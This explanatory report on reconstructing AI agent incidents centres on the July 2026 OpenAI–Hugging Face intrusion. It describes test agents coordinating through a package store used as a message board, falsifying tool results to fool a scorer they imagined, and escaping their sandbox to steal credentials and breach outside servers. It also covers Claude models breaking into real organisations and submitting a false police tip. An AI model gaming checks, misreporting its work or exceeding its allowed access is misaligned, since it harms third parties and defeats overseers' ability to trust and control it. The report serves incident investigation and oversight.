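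Vispute and Kadam distinguish several records that people often call "logs". A *state checkpoint* is a saved snapshot of the run, including the messages and tool results so far, so the run can resume after a crash. An *execution trace* lists the calls to the model and the tools, with their inputs, outputs and durations, and helps developers find faults. A *reasoning record* gives the agent's reason for each action, what it concluded from the result, and how that conclusion changed its plan.

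Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that investigates a database connection failure by checking which servers are accepting connections. In one run it does this because its plan covers every layer of the system in turn, and in another because an error message pointed there. The tool calls and results could be identical in both runs. Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can dependably reconstruct such reasons afterwards in a consistent form, so the agent should record them in fixed fields as it works.

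The argument is more persuasive for comparing thousands of runs than for explaining one incident, where an investigator can often read the model's reasoning text in the checkpoints and traces. Fixed fields are still the agent's own account, but they make that account easier to check. For example, if an agent records that it is ruling out a fault in the network's address lookup, its tool calls should include an address lookup.

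### What logging standards capture

OpenTelemetry is an open project that many companies use to record what their software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out how to record an agent's operations, but is still marked "Development". In the companion *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, the event that holds the chat history is optional, so a company could follow the conventions and still have no copy of what its agent read or wrote.

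Zhao and colleagues reviewed the rules and drafts current in September 2026. A draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, requires audit records that reveal tampering and lists seven minimum fields. These include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. The wholesaler's log could therefore meet the minimum and show a deletion without showing that it covered every "T-" account. OWASP, a software security organisation, asks for those details. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic event logging, from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for certain regulated products. The Act doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

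*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. It also recommends that whoever runs the software coordinating several agents keep those agents' records consistent. *NovaFabric* (2026) also calls for records that let an investigator replay the run, don't depend on one vendor, and can be shared after the operator removes secrets under a signed statement.

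Keeping a log this complete also carries risks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, wants logs that agent systems can't tamper with. It also warns that a complete log may contain personal data and details of access rights, which makes it valuable to an attacker. Some companies may keep less for this reason rather than to hide anything, but they will have less evidence when they investigate a failure.

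### What to save first

People often restart a program that misbehaves, but restarting OpenClaw can destroy evidence because it deletes log files more than 24 hours old at start-up. Its list of subagents disappears even without a restart, since by default each entry becomes due for removal 60 minutes after it is created. Deleted conversations are easier to recover, because OpenClaw only renames the transcript file and removes it from an index. Compaction, which shortens the text an agent works from, can also destroy evidence in any agent whose scaffold doesn't keep the original.

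If the agent is still causing damage, the operator has to stop it, but can do so by revoking its access instead of restarting it. The operator should then preserve the records mostly in order of how soon each could disappear. The table applies this rule to an assistant like OpenClaw, using the record lifetimes that Gruber and Hilgert found on the disk and the provider's retention period that Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025.

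| Order | Evidence | What destroys it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List of subagents | Automatic clean-up | 60 minutes by default, sometimes less |
| 2 | Runtime logs | Clean-up at the next start | 24 hours, if the program restarts |
| 3 | Transcripts, memory and settings | Further work by the agent, edits by users | Until the next change |
| 4 | Logs of outside systems, such as databases and mail gateways | Each system's own deletion rules, faults in storage | Varies |
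| 5 | The model provider's copy of inputs and outputs | The provider's retention limit | 30 days by default at Anthropic; none under a zero-retention agreement |
| 6 | The exact model version and scaffold | Updates, retirement of the model | Until the developer withdraws them |

Copying the disk promptly captures most of the records in the first three rows, but the rest depend on other people, so the investigator should also request those on the first day. Zhao and colleagues recommend that somebody outside the operating company hold a checkpoint of the agent's log so that an auditor can later verify the log against it. An outside checkpoint matters most when the company is investigating itself.

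The model version is last in the table because it usually survives longest, but it may be the hardest item to replace. A company that uses a model over the internet cannot save a copy of it. Once the developer retires that version, the company can still read what the agent did, but can no longer run the same model from the same point to see whether it would act the same way again.

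## How was the timeline of the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident rebuilt?

Three organisations reconstructed this incident from different records. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers about 17,600 actions by the intruders. The company recovered these actions using logs on an outside machine where the intruders had run code. OpenAI investigated its own systems and published a technical report with a table of events. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the agents' transcripts and the messages they exchanged. The transcripts contained the agents' reasoning but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated the times.

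### From an impossible task to a break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of secret data that proves the break-in worked. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off for the test.

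ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40% of its tasks, the flaw can't lead to the flag. OpenAI counts 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model has solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Impossible tasks therefore seem to be the most important condition in the timeline. However, longer working time could also partly explain this pattern, because hard tasks keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board.

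The agents had no direct access to the internet or to one another, but they could all install software from Artifactory, a shared store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them. Agents in earlier runs had been using it as a message board since May, leaving notes for one another. On 4 July they overloaded it, and OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the notes. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the message board was back only two days after OpenAI finished cleaning up.

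The first agents in METR's dataset started at about 21:00 on 7 July (all times are in UTC). By 17:00 the next day, some of them were exchanging messages through Artifactory again. A second message board, which soon became far more popular, was started by an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. This agent discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory. Seven hours later, it concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the output of the flaw it had to use. It had noticed other agents using Artifactory, so at about 23:00 it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages as folder names.

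One agent soon suggested how the test generated its flags, and another later confirmed it. Any agent could now calculate its flag without breaking into anything. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI had no such check, and by METR's account, the agents could have achieved perfect scores by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they spent the next four days trying to deceive that imagined scorer. The timeline should include this false belief as a condition, since most of what follows is hard to understand without it.

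On the morning of 9 July, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 introduced itself on the board. OpenAI had allowed the new agent to work for much longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent became the board's main organiser. It assigned agents to three lines of work: swapping the programs they had to attack for easier ones, tampering with transcripts, and interfering with the grading. While active, it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments from it, directly or through other agents.

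Some of this work put the agents' own runs at risk. One agent announced that it would try to force a restart of its *container*, the closed-off environment in which it ran, and then stopped posting. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. The first agent's transcript ends right after the attempt, so the transcript and the posts support each other.

The attack on Hugging Face began before the handover. At about 08:00 on 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there that might contain useful information, and asked the board whether anyone had credentials. That morning, agents also gained control of a *sandbox*, a supposedly isolated computing environment, which a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. It gave them a more convenient route to the internet than Artifactory. At about 09:40 on 10 July, an agent called 38148c found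 working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online, and posted them. Agents spent the rest of that day trying to create accounts and requesting access to private datasets, mostly without success.

At about 04:40 on 11 July, the agent 38148c uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return internal data, including live credentials. Another agent reproduced the trick and posted instructions. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%, with around 700 involved in total. At about 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and it then coordinated many of the others. By early the next morning, the agents had reached private databases and code.

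The agents knew that nobody had authorised this. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another asked itself whether the plan was ethical. At least one refused to take part. METR also identified an agent that had found an email login on the hacked sandbox and asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as *social engineering* (manipulating people to get access), and the first one obeyed. These concerns rarely limited what the agents did, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

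At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. The others continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Some noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and one reported this to the board.

### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents four days later. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. These matches showed that the two companies were investigating the same incident and made it possible to compare their timelines.

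| Event | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Message board begins | Earlier board in use by 17:00 on 8 July; first message on the main board at about 23:00 | 16:01 on 8 July |
| Agent finds Hugging Face credentials | About 09:40 on 10 July; two credentials | 09:41 on 10 July; 14 credentials |
| Hugging Face server returns internal data | About 04:40 on 11 July | 04:38 on 11 July |
| Agent runs commands on a Hugging Face server | About 16:00 on 11 July | 16:07 on 11 July |
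| Many agents stop at once | About 01:30 on 12 July | No entry |

The times for the main steps of the attack agree to within minutes. This isn't a fully independent check, because METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details.

The seven-hour gap in the first row is probably there because the two sources timed different events. According to METR, PHASEONE10841 discovered that it could create folders seven hours before it posted its first message, which puts the discovery at about 16:00. OpenAI's 16:01 entry marks the first folder confirmed by its records. If this was the agent's first test folder, both times are right, but OpenAI's "message board write" was not yet a message to anyone. Following Benner's rule that every box must name an actor and an action would have made the difference immediately clear.

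The number of credentials is harder to reconcile. In a passage METR quotes, 38148c mentioned "multiple accounts", which fits either number but sounds more like 14. METR added this episode after leaving OpenAI's offices and could no longer check the transcript.

Hugging Face's timeline begins before the breach of its own systems, with activity on the outside sandbox at 02:28 on 9 July. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of that timeline, the intruder had confirmed by 04:01 that it could run code there. OpenAI's table puts the first code execution on the Modal sandbox four and a half hours later, at 08:30, but "first" in a timeline can only mean the first case that the investigators found. If this is the same machine, as seems very likely, the earlier time is more credible because Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox itself. The earlier time also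 fits OpenAI's entry for 03:32, which records agents sharing instructions for breaking into the sandbox.

Hugging Face attributes the whole intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several OpenAI models, whereas METR counts about 700 agents. Many of them sent their commands through the same sandbox, so they probably looked like one intruder from outside. A STEP chart based on Hugging Face's account would have a single row for the attacker. It could show what happened to Hugging Face's servers, but not the request for credentials, the division of labour or the veto of the email.

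METR and OpenAI also describe the motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. It had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 sought solutions or records of other runs. The model labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough because METR didn't check the labels in detail and found the two motives hard to separate. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

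The sources differ most about 12 July. METR describes the attack as winding down after the coordinators stopped, and messages on the board fell sharply. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 3,892 actions on 12 July, about half the 7,677 of the day before, though slightly more than on 9 July. OpenAI's table places some of the most serious thefts after the stop, including the download of Hugging Face's source code almost a day later, at 00:50 on 13 July. Message counts measure how much the agents were coordinating and are a poor guide to how much damage they were doing.

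OpenAI's table gives times to the minute but seldom identifies which agent acted, and it doesn't cite the record behind each entry. METR can usually name the agent but can only estimate the time. The best available timeline therefore uses METR's account to identify the agents, and takes times from OpenAI's table where both clearly describe the same event.

### Estimating the time of each action

One of METR's two main sources was a copy of the part of Artifactory that held the main message board. It contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz". The agents used this prefix because their usual tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, so their messages appeared at the top. Most of the "zz" entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Once reassembled, they came to just over 70,000 messages and files, so counting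 each entry as a message would overstate the traffic about seventeenfold.

The other source was about 1,300 transcripts. Board entries had their own timestamps, but the transcripts had only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI said it couldn't recover a timestamp for every action with the time and computing power available. The order of actions within a single transcript was still clear, but METR couldn't compare the timing of different agents' actions, a comparison the column test in STEP is meant to make.

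METR looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, such as by asking its computer for the date or receiving a web page with a fresh timestamp. Often the agent could learn the time only because it had internet access that OpenAI never intended it to have. A program collected these clock readings and discarded any that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its start and end times. METR sometimes also used the time of an agent's first post on the board. It treated the remaining readings as fixed points and spread the entries between one fixed point and the next evenly over the interval, a method called linear interpolation.

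Suppose that a transcript has a clock reading of 14:02:00 at entry 310 and another of 14:10:00 at entry 330. Twenty steps took 480 seconds, or 24 seconds each. Entry 318 is eight steps after the first reading:

14:02:00 + (8 / 20) × 480 seconds = 14:05:12

The method treats every step as equally long, and this is its main weakness. A step can be a short thought or a command that runs for several minutes. If the step from entry 312 to entry 313 took five minutes, the other 19 steps shared the remaining 180 seconds, or about 9.5 seconds each. Entry 318 then comes after one long step and seven short ones:

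14:02:00 + 300 seconds + 7 × 9.47 seconds ≈ 14:08:06

The estimate is almost three minutes too early. The error is harmless within this transcript because interpolation never changes the order of the entries. But if a second agent had acted at 14:07:00, the estimate would wrongly place entry 318 before that action and make the entry look like a possible cause.

Messages offer some protection against this mistake, because no agent can read a message before another has written it. If an investigator finds the entries where one agent wrote a message and another read it, their order is certain, whatever their estimated times. METR traced many messages this way to piece together its account.

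METR tested the estimates by hiding a clock reading, predicting it from the readings around it, and comparing the two. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds. 90% of errors were no longer than about a minute, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the largest was about nine hours.

These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Clock readings tend to cluster, so a hidden reading usually has others close by, while many ordinary actions do not. The test also provides little evidence of accuracy at the beginnings and ends of transcripts, where there is a fixed point on only one side. METR continued the trend there if at least four nearby readings fitted a straight line well, and otherwise used the approximate start or end time of the run.

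A smaller test avoided the problem of clustering. METR chose ten clock readings and ten actions that lay between readings, and OpenAI looked up the exact times of all twenty. The clock readings were correct to within a few seconds. The interpolated times were correct to within a few minutes, which is good enough for most purposes but clearly worse than a median of 12 seconds suggests. Ten cases are also too few to rule out a fair number of bad estimates. If one in five interpolated times were badly wrong, ten random checks would still all succeed about 11% of the time (0.8^10). METR expects errors of hours in some sparse stretches.

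Errors of a few minutes hardly affect the main story, because its important steps are hours apart. They matter more for working out which agent did something first. For example, on the afternoon of 9 July, one agent explained on the message board how to falsify the results of tool calls. METR found at least three others that seem to have falsified results somewhat earlier, but says its timestamps may be wrong. One apparent case came before the message board existed, which METR believes is a mistake.

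### How much of the activity the transcripts cover

A timeline with accurate times can still omit many events. To find out how much was missing, METR randomly picked 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July. It then had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the action that wrote each message. Zhao and colleagues recommend this kind of completeness check, which here used the message board as the second record.

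The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that was probably responsible but not the action, and for one it found neither. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The first conclusion is reasonable but slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. If the true share were exactly 95%, a random sample of 100 messages would have at most one that couldn't be traced to an agent in the dataset about 4% of the time.

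Some messages without a matching action were sent between half an hour and three and a half hours after their author's transcript ends, which suggests that the stored record stops too early. It is unknown how many transcripts have this problem. Two of the unmatched messages came from one agent whose container had been reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its memory and transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. The agent later found them and wrote in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. From the timing of the resets, METR estimates that they erased 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

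Even with a larger sample, the check would miss any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main message board. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name, and METR's sample came from the same board. Agents also communicated in other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through Artifactory, and METR's searches suggest that the other channels were minor. The figure of 700 attackers is still a count of agents that used the main board.

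On its first two visits, METR had a much poorer dataset of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face or to the flaws that the agents had used. Nobody knew what share of the activity these transcripts covered until METR tried to trace messages to them. METR could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack, and a more careful search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then did the same with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some that the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

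Such a selection is both small and skewed, because searching for signs of the intrusion favours agents that carried it out and can miss those that organised the work or prepared it for other reasons. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in some joint project. It learned only from the fuller set of transcripts that this was an agent's name, usually referring to the successor that had organised hundreds of others. On the same visit, METR also learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. An investigator who had stopped at 285 transcripts would have produced a plausible timeline that left out the most important organiser, and would have trusted records that should have been questioned.

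### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, contain tool calls with false results. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were practising faking results, hoping to convince a scorer they imagined that they had captured their flags legitimately. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but it can't rule it out and knows that its search missed some cases.

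In these transcripts, the tool results were false, but the agents wrote openly in their chain of thought about what they were falsifying and why. METR found no sign that they tried to manipulate their reasoning too. This complicates the usual preference for tool-call records over an agent's own account. The agents had to prepare the falsification through actions that remain visible in the transcript, so an investigator can look for those actions and treat every later tool result in that transcript as unconfirmed.

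OpenAI's account of the tampering is hard to reconcile with METR's. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a different record, or OpenAI was referring only to attempts to change a log after it was recorded. Agents tried to erase earlier parts of their transcripts, but METR saw no sign that they succeeded. Neither report resolves the discrepancy, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

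Any agent could post on the message board under any name. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the total. METR was at first unsure whether each name always belonged to the same agent. With the full set of transcripts, it could trace almost any message to its author, and it found that the names were usually reliable.

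Agents also tried to delete or edit messages. METR saw no attempt succeed, and the agents had little reason to make these changes. But OpenAI copied the board only on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran Artifactory. Those rights would have made it fairly easy to change old messages, and METR had no transcripts from that day to show whether any were changed.

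### What nobody has explained

Some gaps in the reconstruction are small. METR couldn't establish why some agents believed that Hugging Face's servers might host the programs they had to attack, or how the last and most ambitious experiment on the scorer ended. It also doesn't know whether or how the agents used the administrator rights to Artifactory that they obtained on 13 July.

The sudden stop at about 01:30 on 12 July leaves a much bigger gap, because the published timelines don't establish whether a person stopped most of the attack's coordinators or it happened by chance. METR thinks an outside process probably killed the runs. The agents that stopped came from two batches with different starting times, so a common time limit is an unlikely explanation, and METR saw no agents discussing many of them running out of budget at the same time. But it did not check the ends of the stopped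 agents' transcripts to confirm that they were cut off mid-task. OpenAI's event table has no entries between the evening of 11 July and 06:29 the next morning.

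## How should human decisions and interventions enter the timeline?

The published timelines of the Hugging Face attack don't show whether a person stopped the attack's main coordinators on 12 July, because they cover the agents' actions in far more detail than the staff's. An agent's transcript normally includes people only where they typed something to the agent. It leaves out the engineer who gave the agent its login, the colleague who noticed something odd but didn't pursue it, and the manager who restarted the tests. Each of them needs a row on the chart, as do the people who set the task, approved a step or stopped the run. The chart should attribute decisions to individuals rather than to "the company", because two people in one company can know very different things.

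For each decision, the investigator should record what the person could see, what they believed, what options they had, and what the agent was doing at the time. The wholesaler's employee could see only the agent's message, could have refused or asked a question instead of approving, and left no record of what they believed. The agent was waiting for an answer, so a question would have delayed it by a few minutes. A delay is much more dangerous when the agent keeps working while someone reads an alert about it.

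Some of the most important human entries concern people who saw a warning and did nothing. Because the chart has no box for inaction, the investigator can record when the person opened the alert as an event, and the agent's continued access as a condition that lasted from then on.

### Reconstructing a person's view

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker set out a method for this in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002). It assumes that people do what seems reasonable to them at the time, given their goals, their knowledge and the focus of their attention (the principle of *local rationality*). The investigator works through five steps:

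1. Lay out the events in the language of the work, without judgements such as "failed to check the request".
2. Divide the sequence into episodes if it is long. The employee's afternoon might divide into the time before the request, the six-minute wait and the time after the click.
3. Find out how the situation looked to the person in each episode, and how it changed.
4. Identify the person's goals, what they were paying attention to, and which knowledge they were using.
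5. Only then describe what happened in general terms, such as misplaced trust in automation, and link each term to the evidence for it.

In the third step, the investigator separates information that existed from information the person was likely to notice. In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose a day and a half earlier, and the receiver had switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The receiver indicated this the whole time with two small letters, "DR". An investigator who knows about the cable will notice those letters at once, but the officers didn't know about it, and the rest of the display looked normal.

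Dekker also warns against gathering clues from different times and places and presenting them together, as if the person had encountered them that way. This mistake is especially easy to make with agents, because a search can pull six incriminating lines out of a million-word transcript in seconds, even though nobody on duty ever saw those lines together.

### How much the outcome distorts judgement

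Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. A 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found a smaller average effect across many experiments, 0.39 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it do.

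Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a judgement much closer to an investigator's. Some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought it should. Others read much the same evidence but were told that a flood had happened, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Instructions designed to counter hindsight bias made no significant difference.

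Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgement. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients had come to harm. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent. This is strictly *outcome bias*, which affects how good a decision looks, whereas hindsight bias affects how predictable the result looks. People investigating an agent's failure are exposed to both.

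Telling people to ignore the outcome seems to achieve little, so hiding it is better. An investigator can give the evidence up to the moment of the decision to engineers who don't know the case, mix it with similar cases that ended harmlessly, and ask what they would do. This won't work for a famous incident, because every suitable engineer has heard of it. A weaker remedy is to make reviewers argue for the alternatives. Arkes and colleagues (1988) found that neuropsychologists were less prone to hindsight bias if they first had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis.

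### Explaining a decision and excusing it

Critics can object that this approach excuses everyone. Almost every decision makes sense to the person making it, so an investigator who looks for a reason behind it will find one, and a company investigating itself has a strong incentive to look.

Dekker replies that explaining a decision doesn't excuse it. The investigator establishes what the person could see and do, which gives anyone who later judges the person better evidence. That evidence can count against the person. In Tempe, the timeline showed that Uber's system alerted the operator too late, but also that she was looking towards her phone. The aviation researcher Neil Johnston proposed judging such cases with a *substitution test*, which means considering whether another competent person with the same information would probably have acted the same way. If so, punishing this person will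 do little to prevent the next incident.

The reply is convincing as long as the evidence of what someone saw was recorded at the time. People interviewed months later know the outcome and may sincerely misremember what they expected. A chat message sent a minute before the decision is better evidence than either side's recollection. The method also doesn't shield the managers who decided which information would reach the person on duty, because those decisions go on the chart too.

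### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

OpenAI's technical report contains enough human decisions to test the method. In the table, Artifactory is the shared software store that the agents used as a message board, and ExploitGym is the hacking test they were taking. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What people did | What they had found | What agents were doing | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
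| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The board and the internet access | Exchanging notes since 12 May; reaching the internet through Artifactory by 26 May | Whom the team told |
| 27 June | Responders investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test | ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network | Had created two administrator accounts the evening before | The reason for the advice, and who received it |
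| 5 July | Responders took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials | An unauthorised user and plug-ins that could run commands | Had overloaded the server the night before | Whether these responders knew about the findings of 27 June |
| 7 July | Somebody restarted the hacking tests | A rebuilt server with the known weaknesses blocked | Reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July | Who decided, and what they knew |
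| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Had lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July | Whether anyone suspected OpenAI's own agents |
| 19 July | Responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 | An alert from 12:03 about unusual account activity | Breaking further into OpenAI's own systems | When a person first read the alert |
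| 20 July | Responders linked the agents to Hugging Face and cut off their access | Matching credentials | Losing their administrator accounts and message board | |

"OpenAI knew about the message board" is true of the team in May and of the responders on 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know on 5 and 6 July that the board existed, or understand how much the communication between agents mattered, so the leaders' row should stay empty where the responders' row has an entry. That gap is a finding, because the company had the information for more than a week before the restart and, on this account, it never reached the people who most needed it.

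It also makes the restart easier to understand. Someone who knew only about a compromised server would have seen an ordinary security problem, to be solved by rebuilding the server, blocking the weaknesses, telling the supplier and carrying on. OpenAI did all of this within two days. There was some evidence that the repair had worked, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July, although OpenAI doesn't state whether anyone was watching them. Someone who also knew that agents had been organising through the original server for weeks would have had a reason to ask whether they would do it again.

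The advice of 27 June is harder to defend. The responders had already established that agents were communicating through a service meant only for installing software, and were using it to reach other parts of the network. They knew that the test was supposed to be isolated and that the isolation had failed. Suspicious network activity is less alarming when it comes from a hacking test, and the on-call staff may have dealt with many false alarms. Even so, on the published facts the advice looks like a poor decision, even to someone who doesn't know about the attack on Hugging Face. The unpublished reason for it could change that judgement, as could evidence that the staff lacked the authority to stop the test.

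Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents broke out in July through a different weakness. OpenAI also reports that the research model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier message board and the internet access were available. Ending the run would not have undone that training, so the missed opportunity in May may have mattered more.

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop ExploitGym. During this time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, and gained full control of one of the machines that ran Artifactory. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the runs, an agent solved its assigned challenge. Without a row for the agents' actions, a timeline of staff actions would show only an afternoon of investigation. The timeline also needs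 more than one entry for "stopped", because responders removed 22 administrator accounts in the first hours of 20 July, but OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a version of the research model's family on 29 July.

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This is probably true, but it belongs in the analysis rather than the timeline, because it doesn't show how those signals looked at the time or who had to interpret them. The sentence reporting that tests "resumed on July 7" also omits who resumed them. Outsiders can't fill these gaps from METR's report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked METR to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes nearly every decision in the table. Forlini also notes that OpenAI has not published the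 prompt its researchers gave the agents, so the decision that began each run is also missing.

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. They therefore need a reason to let it continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed one to stop it. The change should also help future investigators, provided that staff record their reasons for continuing.

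### Anthropic's misunderstanding with a test partner

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests and stopped them all. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents the next day, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. Neither company knew that it did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between them. On 27 July, Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach. It later found a fourth incident, from January, in an exercise run by Irregular.

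OpenAI's staff had at least two warnings they could have acted on. Anthropic's staff may have had none, so the decisions to reconstruct there are the earlier ones. "Misunderstanding" is too vague for a timeline, because somebody configured the machines, somebody wrote that Claude had no internet access, and each relied on something they had read, heard or assumed. The July report doesn't identify these people by role or describe what they told each other. A chart of the incident would need a row for each company, with a box for every message about network access.

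The false belief then entered the agents' transcripts through a sentence in the prompt. Anthropic at first came close to blaming everything that followed on that sentence, describing the incidents as nearer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, partly on the evidence of reruns from points in the transcripts, it withdrew its claim about what the models had believed and concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated. The human error and the model's behaviour therefore need separate entries in the timeline. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its partners to replace claims about the environment with instructions such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if their author is wrong about the network.

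The timeline's row for people watching the tests is nearly empty. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at either company had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, whether the companies had kept network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. By his account, an earlier reply from Anthropic had not addressed this. He was right to ask, because people unaware of the misconfiguration could still have seen its effects. Someone may have dismissed strange traffic, much as Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives.

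Anthropic describes its approach as a *blameless postmortem*, a software engineering practice in which staff look for the causes of a failure without blaming individuals. People probably speak more freely when they won't be blamed. The timeline still needs to show who did what, but an investigator who wants to protect people can identify them by role.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a tip through its form, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description, but the site gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive,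 among other things, but not submitting forms.

Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay had two parts, with different people responsible for each. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October.

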